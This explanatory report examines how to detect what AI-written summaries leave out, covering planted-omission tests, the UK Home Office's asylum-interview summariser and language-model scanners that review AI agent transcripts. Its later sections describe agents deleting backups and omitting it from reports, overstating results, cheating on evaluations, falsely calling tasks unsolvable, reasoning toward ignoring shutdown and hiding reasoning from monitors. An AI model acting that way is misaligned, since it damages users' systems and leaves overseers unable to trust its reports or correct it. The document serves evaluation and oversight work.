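Unrealistic images may be part of the reason. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners and estimated that the share of threats missed would rise only from 11.7% to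 12.8% if no fake items lay at odd angles.

Fake threats can also show when people miss things. The Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA, 2018) describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. An agency could likewise plant omissions to find out how many digests its staff can review before they start missing more.

All this evidence concerns objects added to an image, whereas a reviewer of a digest has to notice that something is absent. The airport results therefore support the method of measurement but can't predict how many omissions a compliance team will find. The errors that Biro and colleagues planted are closer to the task, but they came from a single experiment rather than routine work.

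### Planting omissions in a compliance team's work

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) gives a protocol for testing judgements about AI output in science. It starts from an independently established answer, keeps a verified reference copy and introduces one known change. A compliance team could adapt it as follows:

1. Someone outside the review team checks a digest against its file and corrects it until it contains every critical fact.
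2. That person removes one critical fact, including any restatement elsewhere in the digest, and keeps the complete version.
3. The altered digest joins the normal queue. Reviewers know that the agency plants omissions, but not in which digests.
4. The reviewer approves the digest or reports a gap.
5. The software reveals the planted omission and restores the complete version before anyone makes a decision.
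6. The team records the result, the time taken and any gaps that reviewers wrongly report in complete digests, which give the false-alarm rate.

Suppose 20 reviewers each read 250 digests a year. Planting an omission in 2% of these gives 100 tests. If the reviewers find 40 of them, the team's detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. That estimate is precise enough to use as *d* in the formula for unnoticed omissions, but not to judge individuals, who would each have only five tests a year. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough comparison between screeners needed about 100 fake threats per person, which would take these reviewers 20 years. Comparisons that affected someone's job would need at least 1.7 times as many.

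The planted omissions should resemble the ones the summariser makes, rather than random deletions. The random sample of rejected pages is a good source of examples, since every missing fact it reveals suggests a type of omission to plant. The team would also have to keep replacing its examples, because reviewers will learn to recognise the old ones.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit. The team could tell reviewers to look for gaps in half of the altered digests and give neutral instructions for the rest. If reviewers caught many more gaps when told to look, that would suggest they had been checking too little.

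Frequent tests also carry a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that if the only threats screeners see are fake images, they may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no fake threat. Reviewers could similarly assume a digest is complete once the software has restored the planted omission, and overlook a real one.

A simpler test checks the summariser instead of the reviewers. Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour recommend that researchers list a few "must-find" studies before they search the literature, and treat a search that misses any of them as a failure. If the safety official has already heard from hospital staff about three serious incidents, they can check in a few minutes whether the digest mentions all three. A missing incident would be a strong reason to distrust the digest, but finding all three would be only weak evidence that it includes the facts the official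 doesn't know.

| | Reading or committing first | Random sampling of rejected pages | Planted omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Missing facts that the reviewer expects or has already read | Omissions that are common among the pages set aside | Poor detection by reviewers, and the conditions that make it worse |
| What it misses | Surprises in pages that nobody has read | Most single, rare facts, and records outside the source set | Real omissions in the digests, and types of omission that nobody thought to plant |
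| Cost | Half an hour for a list, an hour for 30 pages, or double the reading time with a second reader | About 2 hours to rule out a 5% miss rate and 10 hours for 1% | A fully checked digest for each test, and about 100 tests for a useful team average |
| Strength of evidence | Mixed results on wrong advice, and little direct evidence on omissions | Sound mathematics and real use in legal and literature review, but on missing documents rather than facts in summaries | Strong evidence as a measure of airport screening, weak evidence that it improves detection, and only separate experiments on AI text |

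## Government decisions made from AI summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise its interviews with asylum seekers for the caseworkers who decide their claims. In a 2024 pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker used it. After the national rollout in April 2026 they checked only a small sample, and 22% of that sample failed.

### The 2024 pilot

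In an asylum interview, a claimant describes what they fled and what they fear would happen if they returned. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation condenses it into a short document. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summarising tool. In the first trial 60 caseworkers had the tool, and in the second 45 did. Each trial also had a comparison group of 15 who worked without it. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49.

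Specialists removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot's other results therefore cover only summaries that passed this check. Quality reviewers found a similar share of sound decisions in both groups and attributed no errors to the tool, which is encouraging but doesn't show what caseworkers would have decided using the faulty summaries.

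Even with those summaries removed, about six of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey (23%) said they were not fully confident in the information. About 11 thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Some users complained that it didn't show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left that feature out to keep the pilot simple.

The evaluators also interviewed 11 users about over-reliance, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. Their answers are weak evidence, since people may not know what influenced them. For instance, the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients mostly trusted the drafts but missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

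### What the checks found after the rollout

Most public information about the rollout comes from Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that spent six months collecting ministers' answers and freedom of information responses. Its briefing, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries between April and July 2026.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives counts from the Home Office's disclosures. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. They may have flagged the other 19 without failing them. Any summary that fails or is flagged goes to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had reached that stage failed there.

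| Result | Summaries | Share of the 203 | 95% confidence interval, if the sample was random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

If the specialists picked difficult cases, or cases from only a few offices, the true failure rate could lie outside both intervals.

The 0.3% is less certain than the failure count because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that the percentage is based on an estimated 70,000 cases over the four months. That estimate may be too high, because *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), reports that the entire backlog of undecided claims fell below 50,000 in November 2025. If the tool wrote only 20,000 summaries, the specialists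 checked 1% of them.

Either way, the check could measure the problem but do little to reduce it. At a failure rate of 22%, about 220 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty, and specialists, who examined every summary in the pilot, would examine only three to ten of the 1,000.

These results may soon be out of date. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, while WIRED describes it as GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January. If the Home Office changes the model, it will need a new sample to learn how often the new model's summaries fail.

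### How a summary can pass with important facts missing

The pilot's 9% and the later 22% and 15%, which Open Rights Group calls significantly higher, are based on different definitions of failure. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary because information was missing. After the rollout, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score its consistency at 2 or below, according to a Home Office response that Illingworth quotes.

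The marking form has five criteria. One of them, relevance, measures whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score it, but a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score.

Suppose a claimant says on page 6 of a transcript that soldiers detained her in 2021, and on page 38 that they came to her mother's house last spring to look for her. A summary that reports only the detention is consistent with the transcript and gives a caseworker a fair idea of the claim. But the caseworker has to assess whether she is still in danger, and the summary omits the best evidence that she is. A specialist who noticed the omission could call the summary "not useful", but the rule doesn't require them to.

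The later check may therefore have been stricter than the pilot's about usefulness and more lenient about omissions. The figures don't show whether the tool became worse. They also don't include an omission rate, although the specialists' relevance scores would be a close substitute. The Home Office could easily publish the distribution of those scores, which would be more informative than the overall failure rate.

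### Why the pilot's safeguard is hard to keep

To find out whether a summary omits something important, a specialist has to read the transcript. If this takes as long as it took the comparison group, each check costs about 72 minutes, while each summary saves a caseworker 23. The pilot's reported saving covers only the caseworkers' time. The share of summaries that specialists could check before using up the whole saving is:

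**time saved per case ÷ time per check = 23 ÷ 72 = 32%**

| Share of summaries checked | Checking time per case | Saving left per case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 minutes | None: a loss of 49 minutes |
| 32% | 23 minutes | None |
| 10% | 7 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 0.3% | 13 seconds | Almost 23 minutes |

Checking every summary in full would take longer than working without the tool, which may explain why the full check was dropped in the rollout. But the Home Office could have checked one summary in ten and kept more than two-thirds of the time saved. A sample of that size would protect only the cases in it, but it could show whether the tool tends to omit certain kinds of fact or does worse on claims from certain countries. The pilot was too small to test fully for such differences, and its evaluators recommended continuous monitoring in any wider rollout.

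It is also unclear whether the time saved has led to faster decisions. EIN reports that Open Rights Group found monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Those changes could have other causes, such as staffing or a different mix of cases, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions down.

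### Whether caseworkers recover what the summary drops

Ministers' main defence is that caseworkers don't rely on the summary. Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, was asked how the department prevents inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his written answer, *Asylum*, he told Parliament that the tool is "an aid to case working" and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He also mentioned general quality checks and said the department was setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback, but he described no check on each summary before use.

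If caseworkers read every transcript carefully, an omission in the summary does little harm, because they will find the missing fact themselves. Illingworth doubts that they do, since the 23 minutes were saved on reading transcripts. In this view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

That inference is reasonable but not certain. Pilot users said the summary refreshed their memory and oriented them to the claim, and people can read a familiar document faster without skipping any of it. The evaluation measured how long caseworkers spent on a transcript but not how much of it they read. A log of the pages they opened would help settle the question. It would also help to leave a fact out of some summaries on purpose, if caseworkers' notes showed whether they had found it in the transcript.

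Alsherif and Deen point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because a caseworker can read both documents, as the rules require, without comparing them.

Working conditions make a careful reading less likely. When Tuckett's inspectorate surveyed caseworkers in July 2025, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% said quality. Over about a year, 42% of caseworkers left, typically after 11 months in the role, so many will have seen too few claims to know what a summary should contain.

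Inspectors also found that decisions were often poor before the rollout. They calculated that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%. Separately, an internal team found that 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum were supported by too little evidence. Inspectors found that caseworkers who were not using AI were failing to record and assess relevant facts, so a good summary might improve some decisions by reminding caseworkers of what the claimant said.

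Some facts never reach the transcript because the claimant had no chance to say them, so they are missing from the material being summarized. More than 80% of surveyed caseworkers thought the standard two-hour interview was too short, and inspectors found cases in which the interviewer had asked the claimant to limit their answers.

One check that could still catch an omission after the summary reaches a caseworker is the routine review of decisions, which aims to cover 2% of them. A reviewer who reads the evidence might find a fact that both the summary and the caseworker missed. But when senior caseworkers checked the reviewers' work on decisions, they rated only 38% of it satisfactory.

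The other is an inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries. Illingworth found that the inbox received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool produced only 20,000 summaries, a 22% failure rate would mean about 4,400 faulty ones, or more than 600 for every report. Whether caseworkers missed the faults or noticed them and didn't bother to report them, the number of reports is a poor measure of quality.

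### The legal opinion against the tools

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The opinion concludes that aspects of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful.

The legal opinion's central factual point is that the tools write new text instead of indexing the existing evidence. An index would direct a caseworker to the page about the soldiers' visit, whereas a summary of the interview may omit the visit altogether. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers warn that the tools "may 'filter out' crucial information". Johari (2026) adds that nothing in the summary shows where it departs from the transcript.

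Several legal arguments follow from this:

- *Relevant evidence.* A caseworker must consider all the relevant evidence. One who relies on a summary that omits some of it may fail to do so, even without knowing that it exists.
- *Errors of fact.* An inaccurate summary could lead to a decision based on a material mistake, particularly when no safeguard makes the caseworker compare it with the transcript.
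- *Duty to inquire.* A public body has to inform itself adequately before it acts. The Home Office could breach this duty if it did not properly assess the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions.
- *Fairness.* Claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim, and to see the summary.

The last argument matters most for omissions. Only the claimant knows both what they said and which parts matter to them, so they could find a gap in a two-page summary without rereading 50 pages. Showing claimants the summary would take time and often a translator, and many would ask for additions that a caseworker considers unimportant, but it would let the people best able to spot omissions look for them. The Home Office does not tell claimants that it has used the tool. Illingworth notes that they may correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary.

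Ministers say that AI does not make the decision, which doesn't really answer the barristers' argument about filtering. The barristers accept that a person makes the decision but ask what that person has seen. But the barristers' opinion gives one side's case, and it doesn't show that a missing fact has changed the result of any claim. A court would probably want evidence of how caseworkers use the summaries, which the Home Office has largely withheld. Bot Mutiny reports that the UK's data regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received. The borders inspector has also asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

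The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from working with children and vulnerable adults in most of the UK, now attaches an AI summary to every referral. In *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, Illingworth (2026) reported a volume of 1,200 cases a month and found no published accuracy figure.

### Consultations, where a missed response matters less

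The UK government's Consult tool sorts written answers to public consultations into themes, so that officials can see which views people expressed and how often. In May 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the tool's first live use, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Scottish officials also reviewed every response themselves.

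The evaluation compared the themes Consult assigned to each response with those assigned by human reviewers. It used F1, the measure from the tests on missing lines, so any theme Consult missed lowered its score. The Home Office's marking rule, by contrast, lets a summary pass with a low relevance score.

The department said that disagreements between the tool and officials had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. Comparing rankings is a sensible test when the aim is to describe what thousands of people think, since missing one of 300 similar answers changes almost nothing. It is less reassuring about an objection that only one respondent raises, because missing it wouldn't change the ranking either. Comparing theme labels also can't reveal a point that no listed theme covers.

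An asylum claim is more like the unusual objection than the 300 similar answers, because one fact missing from the summary can decide it. Accurate summaries of other people's interviews don't make up for that omission. Before applying Consult's results to individual cases, an agency would need to test how often the tool misses facts that could change a decision.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard that output when necessary. It gives particular attention to systems that supply information for human decisions, as summarisers do.

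These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, including asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act doesn't bind the Home Office in any case, because the UK is outside the EU.

An agency inside the EU might also argue that a summariser is exempt. The Act lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, but it exempts some that only prepare material for an assessment and do not materially influence the decision. In the UK, ministers and the barristers disagree about whether a summary influences the decision.

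Where Article 14 does apply, it calls for awareness but doesn't expressly require anyone to look for missing content. Awareness of a general risk may not help much. Participants in the fault-tree experiment had a similar warning and still gave the missing causes far too little weight. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a related criticism, that a regulation can guarantee the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when intervention is needed. A regulator could interpret the duty to help overseers detect anomalies as covering omissions, since a tool that regularly drops one kind of fact is malfunctioning. But someone would have to compare summaries with their sources to discover the pattern.

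The UK's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for government departments, including knowing AI's limitations, keeping meaningful human control at the right stages and having the right assurance in place. None is specifically about missing content, although a department could hardly assure a summariser properly without measuring what it leaves out. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots ended before the Playbook was published, but both tools were rolled out nationally after it.

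Under the Playbook, departments should also publicly register tools used in decision-making, but neither asylum tool is on the register. The Home Office told Open Rights Group that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Illingworth found that the register does list summarising tools used by the courts, prosecutors and school inspectors.

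Older law comes closer to requiring a search for omissions. Caseworkers have a duty to consider all relevant evidence, whatever a summary contains, so one who never learns of the soldiers' visit may breach that duty. Data protection law also gives people a right to have incomplete personal data completed, depending on what the data is for. A claimant could use that right to ask the Home Office to add the visit to the summary, but only if they knew the summary existed and could read it.

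## AI digests of the records of AI systems

When an AI system has worked alone for hours, there may be nobody who remembers what happened and could spot a gap in a summary, as an asylum claimant could with a summary of their interview. Evaluators then have only the system's records to go on. These are often too long to read, so evaluators increasingly use other language models to summarize them.

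### What a transcript contains

Most of these records come from tests of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) lists what a transcript typically includes: the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and the tools' output. Many transcripts also contain the agent's written reasoning, times, token counts and error codes.

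In an invented test, an agent has to speed up a slow database:

> The agent times a query at eight seconds. At message 31, a tool reports that the disk is full. At message 32, the agent deletes a folder of backups to make room. It then rewrites the query, which now takes two seconds. In its final message, the agent reports that the query is four times faster.

The deletion is one line in what might be fifty pages of commands and output.

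Transcripts can be incomplete too. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, set out to compare the reasoning of four models with their answers. With default settings, GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only a summary of its reasoning. Anyone who condenses the Gemini transcripts is therefore summarizing a summary. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that the software running a test must record all significant parts of what the agent did. If the software failed to record message 32, no later check of the transcript could find the deletion.

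### Scores, searches and summaries

Evaluators condense transcripts into scores, written summaries and the results of searches for named behaviours. All three could be accurate about the database test and still omit the deletion.

| Digest | What it might contain | What it would take to reveal the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Pass" | A scoring rule that checks the backups |
| Search for a named behaviour | "No refusal, no cheating" | A search for destructive actions |
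| Written summary | "The agent rewrote the query and made it four times faster" | A summariser that treats the deletion as important |

A score is the shortest digest of an AI system's records, and it can mislead overseers even about the system's ability. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Across 13 models, the estimated rate of completing the same task five times out of five averaged 20.8% on the original tasks and 40.0% without the flawed ones. The researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find flaws that lowered scores than flaws that raised them. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break company policy under pressure from a customer, although the two models had similar scores.

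UK AISI used searches and counts to examine agent behavior that its own scores didn't show. It ran agents built on nine models ten times each on every one of 71 hacking exercises, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they stated, in effect, that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call every turn.

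A pass rate counts all of these as failures. An official who saw only the pass rates might conclude that a model couldn't carry out an attack when it had refused to try, and someone who later got around the refusals could prove the official wrong. The counts correct this mistake, but they cover only the behaviours that someone decided to count.

### Three reviewers and a rubric

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government body that tests AI, used language models to search its old transcripts for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method:

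1. Three models each receive the transcript, the agent's score and information about the intended solution.
2. They also receive a rubric of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. An "other" category covers cheating that the rubric doesn't list.
3. For each suspected case, a reviewer gives its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
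4. Software combines the reviewers' scores, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5.

The message numbers let a person go straight to the evidence and quickly dismiss false alarms. Like source links in a summary, they don't help anyone find a case that no reviewer flagged. The "other" category could catch an unfamiliar kind of cheating, but it probably wouldn't catch the deleted backups, because deleting them isn't cheating.

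Averaging the reviewers' confidence scores reduces the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistake, but it can also hide a case that only one reviewer recognises. If a reviewer that finds nothing counts as zero, a case that only one of three reviewers flags, with a confidence of 10, averages 3.3 and falls below the threshold. CAISI used disagreements between reviewers to find unclear rules while developing the rubric. An evaluator looking for rare and dangerous acts could keep examining disagreements after the rubric is finished, by having a person read every transcript on which one reviewer is confident and the others find nothing.

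CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers. For example, CAISI asked them to flag every internet search, whether or not it was cheating. People could then remove the false alarms, while a stricter reviewer might have missed some types of cheating entirely. Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to concentrate on reducing misses when an event is rare, such as an agent deleting a database, because there will be few flags to check by hand.

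CAISI also found that reviewers identified unintended solutions much more reliably when they had the intended one. The intended solution gives reviewers something specific to compare with the transcript, as the fact-list check does for a summary. This works well for detecting cheating, because the test's designers know how an agent is supposed to solve the task, but they can't list everything harmful that an agent might do along the way.

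### Seven steps for building a search

Researchers from UK AISI, CAISI and other organisations brought such lessons together in a shared guide, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). In it, they build a "scanner", an automated search for a pattern in transcripts, to find out whether refusals lowered agents' scores on hacking tasks.

| Step | What the team did in its example |
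|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Asked whether anything had made the test results invalid |
| 2. Organise the transcripts | Removed empty or incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts |
| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring attempts, then searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" |
| 4. Refine the question | Asked specifically whether agents were refusing |
| 5. Develop the scanner | Had a model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal |
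| 6. Validate it | Compared its labels with a researcher's |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals for each model |

The third step showed that a word search wasn't enough, because the search found a few refusals but missed clear ones that used none of the chosen words. The second step, which removes incomplete runs, can also lose evidence. Removing them makes sense when measuring how often agents succeed, but an agent that breaks its own test environment may leave an incomplete run that a safety evaluator would want to read.

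To validate a scanner, the team runs it and selects a sample of transcripts that includes every category, both passes and failures, and cases where the scanner was unsure. People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers, and the team compares their labels with the scanner's. One careful person may be enough for an objective feature, such as whether a tool call worked, but a judgement such as whether an output is harmful needs several people because they will often disagree. The guide tells evaluators to sample unflagged transcripts as well if the scanner reports only the cases it detects, and to repeat the validation whenever they change the model that reads the transcripts.

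In the example, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether an agent had refused, and it chose the correct one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the result to Sonnet 4, so it's unclear which one the team validated.

This near-perfect score was based on an incomplete definition of an indirect refusal. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition and ran the scanner on the validation set again. The original score showed that the scanner followed its instructions, but people had to read transcripts to discover that the instructions left something out. Reusing the validation set can also make a revised scanner look better than it is, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on transcripts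 that were not used to refine the rubric.

### Why checking the flags leaves the misses unknown

CAISI had people confirm each instance of successful cheating that it reported. This is good evidence that those cases were real, but checking only what a scanner flags can't show how many cases the scanner missed.

Suppose a scanner searches 6,000 transcripts for destructive actions and flags 100, and people confirm 90 of them. These results are consistent with two very different situations.

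| | Few misses | Many misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that people confirm | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Destructive actions without a flag | 10 | 210 |
| Detection rate, as a share of transcripts with a destructive action | 90% | 30% |

The only way to tell which situation is real is to check the 5,900 unflagged transcripts. As with the pages of the hospital file, a random sample of 299 with no missed cases would rule out a miss rate of 1%, or 59 transcripts, which puts the detection rate above about 60%. But at 50 pages per transcript and two minutes a page, reading the sample would take about 500 hours. A faster plan is to run a broader search over the unflagged transcripts, read most of the results, and take a smaller random sample of the rest.

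Real figures from Santano's study show the same problem. The aim was to find transcripts in which a model's stated reasoning doesn't lead to its answer. In one, the model reasons that it should ignore a shutdown command, then accepts the command in its answer. Santano built a benchmark of 60 labelled transcripts, altering many to create a known inconsistency, and gave three reading models the same instructions.

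| Reading model | Share of flags that were correct | Detection rate, as a share of inconsistent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 71% |

An evaluator who checked only the flags would choose DeepSeek over Haiku, although DeepSeek missed far more. DeepSeek often didn't answer in the required format, which may explain part of its low detection rate. Even Opus never identified self-contradictory reasoning. Santano revised the scanner many times and chose Opus using this same small benchmark, so detection could be worse on new transcripts.

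Santano then used Opus to read transcripts from three other models, and it found inconsistent reasoning in 0% to 26% of them, depending on the model and the test. These rates also depend partly on which model reads the transcripts. If 100 transcripts in a collection were inconsistent, the benchmark suggests that DeepSeek would find 39 of them and Opus 71. An agency that switched from Opus to DeepSeek between two annual reviews could therefore report a large improvement in the systems it oversees even if they had not changed. To avoid this, it could have both models label the same transcripts before switching.

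Model judges may also tend to miss problems. In a joint exercise by UK AISI and other countries' institutes, model judges assessed whether agents had behaved safely in several languages. Their verdicts differed from human annotators' by about 23% on average for one model and 28% for another. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than the annotators because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

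These results support an objection that Kirgis and colleagues discuss: if models read the transcripts, someone has to evaluate those models, and then whatever evaluates them. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a limited stretch of text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so even a model that is unreliable as an agent can read transcripts competently. This reply is convincing for behaviours such as refusals, where the guide's scanner did well, but less so for subtle judgements such as whether an argument contradicts itself.

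### Condensing a run of 13 million tokens

Longer runs make it harder to see what a digest has left out. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present software that puts an agent's activities, token use and other recorded events on one timeline, with links to the transcript. They tested it on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a machine-learning research paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words. The main agent gave sub-agents 79 assignments, and the sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens.

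A language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with a single research activity, such as debugging or writing up. It did this five times, and all five labels agreed for 474 outputs (82%). That agreement measures how consistent the model was, but the model could have made the same mistake all five times. Pilditch and colleagues had no expert labels to compare with the model's labels, so they couldn't measure its detection rate.

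Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled as proposing a hypothesis. The agent may have had few ideas of its own, or the digest may have omitted them. Each output gets only one label, so if it mostly runs code but also suggests a new explanation, the label leaves out the suggestion. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour didn't happen. Their links let an evaluator check for missed hypotheses by reading the outputs most likely to contain one, which wouldn't be possible with only a score.

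The sub-agents are a larger gap. The software labelled each one by what the main agent had asked it to do, which may differ from what it did. If a sub-agent told to check references deleted some files instead, its label would still describe checking references. A separate search found 922 cases in which one agent had read a file that another had written. These cases give evaluators somewhere to start, but the purpose of 558 of them remained unclear.

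Two default settings could also lead to omissions. The built-in tool for dividing a run into phases reads at most 300 characters of each message, although the labels in this case study came from the full text. And if the user doesn't specify which of an agent's several attempts at a task to analyse, the software picks the earliest successful one. An evaluator who kept that default would miss an attempt in which the agent failed and did damage. Selecting every attempt fixes this but leaves more material to review.

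### Models' accounts of their own work

The easiest digest of a run to get is the agent's own final report. In the database test, the agent truthfully reports that a query runs four times faster but leaves out the deletion.

Such reports can also exaggerate. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the agents had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. A policy official who relied on those write-ups would have thought AI was closer to automating AI research than it was. Epoch could correct them because it had measured the human method's gain, but an evaluator often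 has no such figure.

Another way to check an agent's account is to look up its references. Pilditch and colleagues searched three public registries for the 46 references in the research paper from the Transect run and could not confirm 18 of them. For a human-written paper on the same question, they could not confirm 4 of 69. Registries can omit genuine references, so the 18 aren't necessarily invented, but a reviewer can start with them. This kind of check finds doubtful statements, but not experiments that the agent ran and left out of the paper.

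A model is a poor judge of its own report. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Evaluators have one advantage over people checking summaries of ordinary documents. Tool calls follow a fixed format, so ordinary software can list every command that deletes a file, sends a message or changes a permission. A reviewer who compared that list with the agent's report would see that the report omits the deletion at message 32. The list could run to thousands of routine commands, and some harmful actions look harmless on their own. But the list comes from the record of what the agent did, so it doesn't depend on what the agent chose to report. This is especially important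 because a model might leave something out deliberately.

### Translating internal activity into text

A complete list of an agent's actions doesn't explain why it took them. Evaluators have relied on the agent's written reasoning for that, but this reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

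One response is to translate a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in its work. One copy of the model turns the activation into a text description. A second copy sees only that description and tries to rebuild the numbers:

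**activation → text description → rebuilt activation**

Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description therefore has to carry information about the model's state, and the researchers found that descriptions grew more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods. In a separate test, researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, and AI agents investigating it did better with the descriptions than without them.

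These descriptions are also digests and can have the same faults. Training doesn't explicitly reward a description for being faithful. A description could omit a thought that accounts for only a small part of the activation with little effect on the rebuilt numbers, even if that thought is what an evaluator most needs to know. Such omissions are harder to check for than those in a digest of a document, because the source is a list of numbers that nobody can read directly.

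Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. An evaluator can treat a worrying description as a reason to investigate, but should still examine the agent's actions when the description looks harmless.
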